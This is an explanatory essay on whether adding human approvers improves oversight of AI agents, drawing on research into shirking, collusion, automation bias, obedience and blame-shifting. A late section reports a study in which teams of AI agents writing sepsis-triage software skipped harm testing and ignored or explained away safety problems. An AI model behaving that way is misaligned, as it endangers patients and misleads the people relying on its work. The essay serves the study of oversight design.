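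If one person working alone catches 90 per cent of harmful actions (p = 0.9), two people break even when each catches about 68 per cent, so the gain vanishes if each person's catch rate falls by 24 per cent. For p = 0.136, a figure from a study of people approving AI agents' actions, the break-even rate is about 7 per cent, a fall of 48 per cent. Poor checkers' catch rates can fall proportionally further than good checkers' before the gain vanishes, because two poor checkers rarely catch the same action. However, two people at the lower break-even rate would still let through more than 86 per cent of harmful actions.

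The best-known warning about splitting oversight concerns nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might make a site less safe.

Sagan's first objection was common-mode failure. A second aircraft engine protects against the first one stalling, but each extra engine could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, each extra guard might be working for the attackers. His second objection was shirking, since guards who count on each other may each do less. His third was overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer may take bigger risks, for instance by running more dangerous facilities.

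Overcompensation can cancel the benefit of adding a second approver for an AI agent's requests. For example, a second approver might raise a company's catch rate for harmful requests from 90 to 99 per cent. If the company feels reassured and gives the agent so many new permissions that harmful requests rise from 10 a month to 100, one harmful action still gets through each month, even though both approvers work as well as hoped.

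In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards nobody is effective. A reply in the same issue of the journal, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), showed that this collapse does not occur if each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table applies the formula for independent checkers to Sagan's assumption and to two of Bunn's.

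| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, the second guard is worth having. Each guard's effectiveness falls from 75 to 60 per cent, a drop of a fifth, and a second guard improves security as long as the drop is less than a third. The problems start with the third guard, so this example gives a company less reason to worry about going from one approver to two than from two to five.

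Bunn thought the multiplicative version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that individual effectiveness drops to zero after a handful. He also listed reasons why guards might be more effective in larger numbers. Guards at some American plants reportedly said they would run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. With more people on duty, a site could also require two to be present for critical tasks. A single traitor, who is a serious problem among five defenders, may matter little among twenty.

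The argument about courage has no obvious counterpart for someone reading an agent's log. The argument about staffing still applies, because a company with only one engineer on duty cannot run a four-eyes rule. Some of Bunn's warnings about adding people also apply. A company that gets its second reviewer by making existing staff work longer hours, or by hiring in a hurry and cutting the training, may weaken its oversight more than social loafing would have.

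But Bunn's main reply was that nobody knew the shape of the curve. He found no public data on how strong Sagan's effects were at any given size of force, and he doubted that a single effectiveness figure made sense unless the attack was specified. A force that reliably beats three attackers may lose to ten. The p in all these formulas has the same weakness, because a catch rate applies to a particular mix of requests. An engineer might stop 90 per cent of clumsy deletions and 20 per cent of those that an agent describes persuasively.

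Bunn proposed measuring the curve with mock attacks, which nuclear sites already run using weapons like those in laser tag. Guards know when a test is happening, so they are unlikely to shirk during it. Companies that use AI agents can run more realistic tests by secretly planting fake harmful requests among the real ones.

### Why people might relax, and how far

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) derives shirking from self-interest instead of assuming it. In the model, several people independently watch a system for errors. If all of them miss one, the system crashes and they all suffer the same punishment. Watching more carefully takes effort, so each person weighs that effort against the chance that it will prevent a crash. As the team grows, a colleague is more likely to catch what one person misses, so each person watches less carefully and becomes more likely to miss an error.

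Whether the team as a whole gets worse depends on how quickly careful work becomes harder. In Cheng's model, adding people reduces crashes only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring, with respect to a person's chance of missing an error, exceeds 1. If it always takes a person the same effort to halve their misses, the elasticity is exactly 1 and extra people make no difference. At this break-even point, an engineer who would miss 10 per cent of errors alone misses about 32 per cent with one colleague, and the pair together still miss 10 per cent, although each is behaving sensibly.

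Adding people helps if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and hurts if it takes less. It might hurt, for example, when learning to read an agent's log takes a long time but reading it afterwards takes little effort. One engineer working alone would learn, but three might each decide that the others will. The model leaves out professional pride, habit and any manager who can see how carefully each person works. It also assumes that every member receives the full punishment, so the result doesn't come from people sharing the blame.

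*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test Sagan's three objections, separately and together. At the start, a site has eight guards and needs ten. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire until security seems adequate, which works when nothing else changes.

To represent common-mode failure, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the managers can properly supervise only ten guards. With twelve guards, each is 20 times as likely to be an infiltrator, and infiltrators make the attackers stronger. Security improves at first, then falls before it reaches its target. The managers respond to the decline by hiring more guards, which reduces security further.

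Shirking alone did not have this effect. In the simulation, 12 guards were as effective as about 8 attentive ones, but individual effectiveness never dropped below 55 per cent, so 20 guards were as effective as 11. Managers who kept hiring eventually got the security they wanted but wasted a lot of money. When shirking and infiltration were combined, however, the extra hiring brought in more infiltrators. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security either, though it led managers to open new facilities until the site was vulnerable to infiltration. Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the simulation supported the objections about common-mode failure and shirking but not the claim that overcompensation backfires.

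Ghaffarzadegan chose the simulation's numbers, so it tests Sagan's logic more than his facts. If effectiveness could fall towards zero, as in Sagan's own example, shirking might well have made adding guards backfire. The remedy that worked in the simulation was to expand managers' capacity to supervise as the guard force grew. For a company with a growing team of approvers, that would mean paying somebody to check their work.

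### Effort in a team

Cheng's watchers face a version of a more general problem that Holmstrom (1982) analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. When people produce something together, an employer can see what the team achieves but not how hard each member worked. Holmstrom showed that if the members divide everything they produce among themselves, no way of dividing it will lead all of them to make the efficient effort.

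Suppose an extra hour of careful work by either of two engineers saves $100, and each would give up $60 to avoid it. The hour is worth working, but if they split the savings equally, the one who works it gets only $50, so neither does. Giving one of them 70 per cent solves the problem for her and worsens it for the other. For each engineer to feel the full effect of slacking, a $100 loss would have to cost both of them $100, but a sharing rule can only divide the $100 loss between them. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) extends this reasoning to a full proof for every possible sharing rule, including those with sudden jumps in pay.

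The solution is to have an outsider keep whatever the team forfeits. Each member receives a bonus only if the team reaches its target, so anybody who slacks loses the whole bonus. An employer can easily be that outsider, for example by cancelling the bonuses of all three engineers if the database is lost.

The theorem and its remedy require strong assumptions: output depends only on effort, not luck; members care only about money and effort; and the employer knows exactly what output full effort would produce. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the remedy does not generally work for people who dislike risk. He also found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a bad result, can sometimes restore efficient effort without an outsider.

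Luck matters a great deal in oversight because harmful requests are rare, and an engineer who skims every request may go a year without losing a database. Redundant checks further weaken the link between one person's care and the outcome. If three engineers check independently and each catches 90 per cent of problems, raising one engineer's rate to 91 per cent improves the group's by only 0.01 of a percentage point, since her effort matters only when both colleagues miss the problem. In a chain of three, where all must succeed, the same improvement raises the group's rate by 0.81 of a point. A joint penalty for failure therefore gives a person in a chain far more reason to be careful.

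Holmstrom's model assumes that individual contributions can't be observed, but dividing the roles can also make them observable. If the log shows a warning from the observer at 2.03 and no message from the relay, the employer knows to question the relay's work. When three engineers all click "approve" on a request they should have refused, the log shows only that all three were wrong, and perhaps how long each had the request open.

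*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models an employer who is also unwilling to punish the innocent. Her project needs effort from at least two team members, and any member can take charge and ask the others for help. She sees only whether the project succeeded. If it fails when all the members are formally responsible, she can't tell who should have stepped forward, so she blames nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing.

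Naming one responsible person solves the problem only if the employer cannot blame the others and the named person can get help from colleagues. If the employer could still blame the others, the appointment would change nothing. This supports having a single outcome owner, but on stricter terms than most organisations would like. The head of infrastructure would need enough authority to make the engineers do their part, and the company would have to promise not to punish the engineers for a failed project. Baum and colleagues' view that several people can each be fully answerable may be ethically right, but applying it may still weaken incentives in a case like this one.

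### The price of silence

The best arrangement changes if overseers may be dishonest, because one of them may help a harmful action along. Suppose each of three approvers independently has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to approve a deletion they know is harmful. If any one of them can approve it alone, the chance that it goes through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If all three must approve it, the chance is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Sagan's worry about insiders is therefore compatible with accountants' faith in segregation of duties, since adding people raises the risk when any one of them can do the harm alone and lowers it when all of them must take part.

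However, a person's willingness to help may depend on the size of the bribe. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; revised version published 1986) models an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how easy the worker's task was. The worker gains by passing off an easy task as a hard one, and can share that gain with a supervisor who hides the proof. To prevent this, the owner must either pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it, or reduce what the worker stands to gain.

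In one example, a developer will earn a $5,000 bonus if the agent finishes the storage clean-up by Friday, but an observer has a log entry showing that the volume is in use. The developer would pay the observer up to $5,000 to stay silent, so the company must offer the observer more than that for the log entry or pay the developer a smaller bonus. If the developer can repay the observer only in favours, which are worth less to the observer than they cost the developer, the company can offer a smaller reward.

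In Tirole's model, the supervisor can conceal evidence but cannot forge it, and the supervisor and worker keep their secret bargain even though no court would enforce it. If the company paid for each problem reported, an observer who could invent problems would have a reason to do so, and the rate of wrongly blocked actions would rise. If the parties couldn't trust each other to keep the bargain, the company could pay less. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds another kind of bargain, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to look for evidence. This bargain is harder to prove afterwards, because an observer who never opens the log has no evidence to hide.

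Splitting supervision among several people can reduce the cost of keeping them honest. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models self-interested regulators who might collude with the firm they regulate. Dividing tasks and sources of information among several regulators can limit what each can offer the firm in exchange for a bribe.

In a simplified example, one overseer has found altered payments, and a second may or may not have found suspicious permissions. The first overseer's silence is worth $8,000 to the developer if the second has found nothing, but only $3,000 if the second has found something, because the developer is then in trouble anyway. A single overseer who checked both payments and permissions would know when his silence was worth $8,000 and could demand the full amount. When the roles are split, the first overseer doesn't know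 what the second has found. To be sure the developer accepts, he can ask for only $3,000, so the company can keep him honest with a reward slightly above that.

Laffont and Martimort's result depends on these cautious demands, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. An overseer willing to gamble on $8,000 might still need a larger reward. The example also requires that the two overseers don't tell each other what they have found. If they share their findings and bargain together, the developer in effect faces a single overseer again. But to catch honest mistakes, a company needs its overseers to share information, because what the observer finds is useless until it reaches the approver.

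## Experiments on people who share a monitoring task

Experiments are needed to measure how much less careful people become when they share a task, since models can only be used to calculate how much less careful two overseers can become before they do no better than one. The best-known experiment is about emergencies. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of someone who seemed to be having a seizure and begged for help. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed that one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who believed that four others were.

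Each student was less likely to go for help in a group, but a real victim would not necessarily have been worse off. If the listeners had acted independently, at least one of two would have gone for help about 86 per cent of the time, and at least one of five about 84 per cent. The extra listeners would have made almost no difference to the victim's chance of getting help, as Cheng's model of shirking predicts at its break-even point.

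In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of experiments on more than 7,700 people and confirmed that people help less when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these more easily. That exception is unlikely to help a company whose AI agent asks to delete an "unused test volume", because the request doesn't look like an emergency.

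Darley and Latané's students knew that something was wrong, but an overseer usually has to find the problem first. That takes effort, so social loafing matters as well as diffusion of responsibility. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes early rope-pulling tests in which people in pairs pulled 7 per cent below their ability and people in groups of eight pulled 51 per cent below it. Some of this loss could have come from people pulling at different moments. But in 1974 other researchers found a similar drop in people who only thought that others were pulling with them, so part of the loss must have come from reduced effort.

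### Watching the same machine

Overseeing a machine also risks automation bias, and one might expect a second person to reduce it. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested this with a flight simulation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment more fully, along with another that shows how strong the bias is in people working alone.

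In the solo experiment, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced 94 of the 100 events but stayed silent for the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid was still useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

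The crew experiment involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. This time the aid missed six events and also gave six false instructions, for example by announcing that a gauge was in the red zone when it wasn't. Crews and individuals missed an average of 1.85 events and followed an average of 3.25 false instructions, with no significant difference between them on either measure. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did a "Verify" prompt on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut the number of false instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce the number of missed events.

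However, only the pilot could press the buttons. The co-pilot watched the display and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Unlike a second approver with a veto, the co-pilot had to get somebody else to act. The error counts don't show whether co-pilots missed the events, noticed them but said nothing, or told a pilot who ignored them.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), at the Technical University of Berlin, later measured checking directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They put 36 people, nearly all students, in charge of a simulated chemical plant. Participants had to order chemicals, exchange coolant and supervise an automated system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings, and the computer logged each click. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner in the next booth shared the supervision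 and that only the team's result would count.

In about 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 of 144 diagnoses (78 per cent), while people who believed they had a partner checked 84.56 (59 per cent). By the break-even formula, two people would match a lone checker if each checked about 53 per cent, so the pairs should have come out slightly ahead, and they did. At least one partner fully checked 125 of the diagnoses, compared with 112.28 for people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). A gap at least this large would appear about 18 per cent of the time even if sharing made no real difference.

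Cymek and colleagues concluded that sharing the task had not made the system more reliable. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured how often people looked, not how many faults they would have caught.

More worryingly, people with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. The pairs had a clear lead for about the first eight minutes, but it almost vanished afterwards. Both groups reported about the same motivation and sense of liability, so asking overseers whether they feel responsible may not reveal who is checking less.

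Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already tested a remedy in a similar experiment with 46 people. Those who shared the supervision checked less than those who worked alone, and more often missed a surprise failure. The reduction in checking was smaller in a third group, who also shared the supervision but expected the researchers to track each person's checking and report it back to them.

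Cymek ran two further experiments, published as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback, each checked about as much and found about as many failures as someone working alone, so pairs had an advantage over one person.

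Participants were due to receive the feedback only after the experiment, so it can't have taught them anything during the task. Just expecting it was enough to reduce loafing. Someone who approves an agent's requests could be told what share of planted requests they personally caught. A monthly figure for the whole team would be easier to produce, but it would recreate the conditions in which people loafed.

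### Checking after a colleague

In many organisations, one person checks the work after another has finished. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on this arrangement. In one, by Conte and Jacobs (1997), people looked for errors in a document that somebody else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the reviewer was less reliable.

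Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemicals while also doing two other tasks. When the check was blind, neither the first nor the second checker reduced their effort. In the informed version, the second checker saw the verdicts of a highly reliable colleague. These second checkers checked much less, found fewer defects and didn't put the saved effort into their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

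Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which was hidden in visual noise among decoy Fs. Each image stayed blurred except inside a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. The 320 images contained 36 targets. Some participants searched alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of strangers.

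The partners worked separately on computers that the researchers only pretended to connect. Cymek combined their results afterwards, counting a target as found if either person had found it. The blind experiment had 60 participants and the informed one had 57. In the informed experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but followed a script. The script marked every target correctly in the first three quarters of the session, then none of the nine in the last quarter, as if a good colleague had become tired.

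| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind check: targets found, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Informed check: targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Informed check: false alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

In the blind experiment, people did not loaf when working in pairs. The pairs found 71 per cent of the targets, somewhat more than the 64 per cent expected if two people worked independently and each did as well as those searching alone. The pairs also raised more false alarms than people searching alone (3.00 against 1.60 over the session), as expected when either person's mark counts.

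When the check was informed, second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, 7.02 seconds compared with 8.89. But they weren't significantly quicker than people working alone, and in the last quarter they found about as many targets. More strikingly, second inspectors raised very few false alarms, perhaps because they had come to see their job as quickly confirming someone else's marks.

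The informed pair's score calls for some caution because it combines the finds of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who never saw those finds. In a real informed check, a second inspector might see four correct marks and assume that the first had found everything. Because the script never marked a harmless spot, the experiment also can't show whether a second inspector would remove a colleague's false alarm, as an approver who reviews a colleague's rejections would need to do.

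*Lean back or lean in?*, a related study from 2023, replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct until the last quarter, when it missed five of the 24 defects. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

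The students who followed the robot still inspected almost all of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. They seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. A company that measures how long an approver keeps an agent's log open, or whether they scroll to the end, could easily miss this kind of inattention.

The inspection as a whole may still have been better with the robot. If the students left the robot's 19 correct marks in place, each team ended the last quarter with about 22 of the 24 defects. Someone working alone would have found about 20, if the 84 per cent rate for the five defects the robot missed held for all 24. The overall result can therefore improve even when the checker becomes less attentive, as long as the first check is good.

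Bertović found no loafing in people with more relevant training. The participants, mostly trainees in non-destructive testing, examined ultrasonic images of copper canisters made to hold spent nuclear fuel. In the first experiment, 29 of them did the task twice, once alone and once believing that a colleague would repeat the work afterwards. They did equally well both times. But they missed only about one of the 37 signs of possible defects on average, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a small loss of effort.

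In the second experiment, 55 participants checked a report by an earlier inspector. Some heard that this inspector had many years of experience. This made no difference, although Bertović had expected it to make them less careful. All received a report with 13 errors, four more than Bertović had planned, and most judged their own work to be at least as good as the inspector's. They found more of the defects than the inspector had and removed most of the false alarms, but they left as many sizing errors as the original report contained.

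Bertović suggests that the participants were compensating for a poor colleague. In an earlier experiment by Marold (2011), people who heard that their partner might loaf also worked harder. This is encouraging for people who oversee an unreliable agent. But most agents that companies trust with important systems are right most of the time, so the situation of their overseers is closer to that of the students who followed the robot.

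### Pairs matching faces

The EU AI Act's rule that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications makes sense only if two people match faces better than one. Laboratory experiments suggest that they do. David White and colleagues (2013) pooled several people's separate judgements on whether two photographs showed the same person, and the pooled answers were more accurate than a typical individual's. Dowsett and Burton (2015) had people decide in pairs instead. The pairs were more accurate than individuals, and the weaker partner still benefited when later working alone.

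Talking helps in other visual tasks too, though not always. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) had pairs judge which of two brief displays contained a faint target, and discuss it when they disagreed. Partners of similar ability did better together than the better of the two did alone. When their abilities were very different, the pair did worse than its better member, probably because they gave too much weight to the weaker partner's confidence.

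Face matching is a favourable case for adding a second person because both people can look directly at the evidence, and because the task is difficult and people make different mistakes on it. Laboratory tests usually include many pairs of photographs that show different people, whereas an identification system proposes the faces that look most alike and may be right nearly every time. After confirming 200 correct matches in a row, the second employee checking matches at a broadcaster might look less carefully at the next one than a student in an experiment would.

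Two administrators who approve an agent's actions are in a similar position only if both can see more than the agent's summary. Otherwise, discussing the summary may just make them more confident in it.

### What makes the second person useful

Individual feedback has the best support, because researchers assigned people to receive it or not within the same experiment and found a benefit more than once. The evidence for blind checks is weaker, because Cymek and Manzey tested blind and informed checks in separate experiments, and blind and informed pairs did about equally well in Cymek's mammogram task. Blind checks probably matter most when the second checker is busy with other work and the first seems almost perfect.

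People don't always need feedback to keep working hard, however. Like the people who loafed in the chemical plant, the blind inspectors in the mammogram task expected only a team evaluation, yet they worked as hard as those who searched alone. Their search was difficult and they had nothing else to do, whereas the plant operators had two other jobs and an automated system that, in the 2016 experiment, never gave them reason to doubt it.

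One explanation comes from Karau and Williams (1993), who argue that people in a group work hard when they expect their effort to improve the group's performance and when that performance leads to something they value. One diligent person could check every diagnosis in the chemical plant, so a second person's effort might seem pointless. In the mammogram task, one person found only about 40 per cent of the targets, which left plenty for a partner to find. By this reasoning, a second approver will probably take more care over an agent's hardest requests than over hundreds of requests that any colleague could handle. The experiments differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty.

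People can judge a case independently first and discuss it afterwards. Bertović describes how German nuclear plants do this for certain manual ultrasonic tests. An inspector for the plant owner and another for the authority each carry out the inspection without seeing the other's results, then compare them until they sufficiently agree. Two administrators reviewing a deletion request could likewise record separate verdicts before they talk. Whoever spotted the recent booking could then still explain why it matters.

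Even then, the checks would not be fully independent. The nuclear inspectors often know each other and probably know the results of earlier inspections. In a small company, an administrator may guess from the time of day which colleague made the first check, and from that colleague's habits what the verdict was.

### What students can't show about trained staff

Most participants in the Berlin experiments were students in their twenties who spent about an hour on an unfamiliar task for a small payment or course credit. Missing something could not cause deaths or data loss. A professional might take more care because the consequences are real, or less because the work has become routine.

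Loafing could get worse over time. In an interview in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek said that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. The downward trend in the 2016 experiment is consistent with this, but 48 minutes is too short to show what happens after six months.

The events people watch for are also much more common in most experiments than at work. One in ten of Cymek's images contained a target, while breast screening finds about three to five cancers per 1,000 screenings. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An approver who sees one dangerous request a month could therefore be much less alert than Cymek's participants, whether or not a colleague shares the work.

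People in a laboratory also know that someone is studying them. Bertović describes a study by Gaal and colleagues (2009) in which experienced inspectors took hours over an area they would normally cover much faster, because they feared that their superiors would judge them. Once the researchers assured them of anonymity, they worked as usual. The fear of evaluation that distorted this study is close to the effect that individual feedback is meant to have. The study also shows that extra care can take more time than any company could allow for every approval.

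There are reasons to expect better results outside the laboratory. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2022), in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, review field studies and studies of imagined situations in which people often worked harder in groups than alone. They argue that psychologists came to see lost effort as nearly inevitable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments. But their review covers group work in general, and people may find it easier to stay motivated when they can see their team winning than when they are waiting for a rare mistake.

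Two-person crews are normal in aviation, but there is little direct evidence on trained crews, and the benefit of the second person's monitoring is uncertain. Skitka mentions a companion simulation at NASA in which pilots working in pairs still showed automation bias. That study had no pilots working alone for comparison, so we can't tell whether the second pilot reduced the bias. Jarvis, in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that researchers have mostly studied individual pilots at the controls and have rarely examined how a crew monitors its instruments together.

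### Recent experiments with AI

There seem to be no experiments yet that compare several people overseeing one AI agent with a single person doing so. Three studies from 2026 address parts of the question.

In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people imagined processing bank loans in a team whose decisions turned out to be discriminatory. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their own responsibility at 47.81 on average if their teammate was an AI and 40.81 if it was a person. This small difference suggests that a human colleague may dilute a person's sense of responsibility more than an AI does. If so, adding a second human approver could make the first feel slightly less responsible. As with the chemical-plant operators, however, such ratings may not reliably predict what people do.

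Overseers can also fail without loafing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. They did plenty of checking, by running tests and inspecting outputs, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident in every task, although they were much better at finding the defects in some tasks than in others. A second person would probably have helped only if they ran a different test.

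The third study concerns teams made up entirely of AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

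With Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and about 1 to 5 points for two less capable ones. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system for harm and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they found outside their own part of the work.

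Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with a designated safety lead, an agent that could change any part of the software to fix a problem.

This is weak evidence about people. Developers train AI agents to follow instructions closely, which may make them unusually reluctant to step outside an assigned task. The single agent's choice is also only a benchmark, because no solution to the task met both goals. But human organisations also use one of the arrangements that failed, in which agents that noticed a safety problem had to report it to the manager, which decided what to do. The engineer who can only write to a shift lead is in a similar position, and a stop button would give her some of the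 safety lead's power to act.

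## Experiments on relaying orders, delegating and cheating together

An overseer who notices a harmful action may still let it happen, perhaps because a superior wants it done or because stopping it would cost the overseer a bonus. Experiments on obedience, blame and bribery show how people behave when they know an action is wrong but share the job with someone else.

### Passing on an order

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. About 65 per cent of volunteers in the standard version continued to 450 volts. According to a textbook table, Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, the figure rose to 92.5 per cent when the volunteer was not directly responsible for giving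 the shocks.

In 1974 Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann ran an experiment with Australian students in which a "transmitter" passed on the experimenter's orders and an "executant" gave the shocks. Each student took one role, and an accomplice of the researchers played the other. Of the transmitters, 54 per cent continued to the maximum shock, compared with 28 per cent of the executants. Men obeyed more than women in both roles. Among transmitters, 68 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women continued to the maximum, compared with 40 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women among executants.

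So people found it easier to pass on a harmful order than to carry it out. Dividing the job could still have protected a real victim, because either person could refuse. If a typical transmitter had worked with a typical executant, the shocks would have reached the maximum in about 15 per cent of cases (0.54 × 0.28).

That protection largely disappears when the executant is an AI agent. An administrator who approves a deletion is in roughly the transmitter's position, since the agent does the deleting. Agents refuse some orders, but an agent that has just asked for permission to delete a volume is very unlikely to refuse once permission is given. If administrators obeyed as often as Kilham and Mann's transmitters did, the harm would go through in 54 per cent of cases.

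A relay usually passes on warnings rather than orders, so the experiment is relevant to a shift lead mainly when pressure comes from above. For example, a director might want the clean-up finished tonight, and the shift lead might pass that on to the administrator.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often staff would obey today. Miller, commenting on a partial replication by Jerry Burger, notes that later studies found obedience rates similar to Milgram's, but most of those studies are decades old. Burger's study, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. About 70 per cent of participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's. That suggests obedience has not faded much, but Burger's participants gave the shocks themselves rather than passing on orders.

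An approver's situation also differs from a volunteer's in ways that could make refusal either less or more likely. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when the victim was in the same room (40 per cent), and an administrator who sees only the name of a storage volume is far from the customers who will lose their bookings. But refusing is part of an approver's job, whereas Milgram's volunteers had to take on that role unprompted while the experimenter told them to continue.

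### Handing over a decision

People may also split a decision to avoid the consequences of making it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich who played in groups of four for real money. Player A could divide 20 points equally, or keep 9, give 9 to player B and leave 1 for each of the two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. One of the receivers could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

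When A chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. The players in A's position seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 per cent when receivers could not. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

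Receivers did not learn to see through this with practice. In a ten-round version, they spared the delegators throughout, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

But delegation did not clearly make outcomes worse. When punishment was possible, 61 per cent of groups ended with the fair split if A could delegate and 63 per cent if A could not. Without punishment, the figures were 20 and 35 per cent. Each version had only about 35 groups, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence that delegation shifts blame than that it increases harm.

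In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from A, more than twice as much as when a person had made the unfair choice. An AI agent differs from a die, but it too has nothing to lose. If people treat it like the die, managers who let an agent act without human approval will keep much of the blame for what it does. Appointing a human approver would give them someone to shift the blame to, even if the approver never stopped anything.

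Sharing a decision may also change how responsible people feel, regardless of how others judge them. In 2017 Frederike Beyer and colleagues had participants stop a marble before it rolled off a slope and crashed, sometimes alone and sometimes with a partner who could also stop it. When participants stopped the marble themselves, they reported less control over the result if the partner could also have acted. Their brain activity also showed a weaker response to the result, so they were probably not just being modest in their ratings.

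The marble task suggests that a second approver can weaken the first approver's sense of having caused an outcome, even when the log shows who clicked the button. But the effect came from a game played for points, and feeling less in control need not make anyone act worse. As the chemical-plant operators showed, such feelings don't closely match behaviour.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that automated systems often have a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

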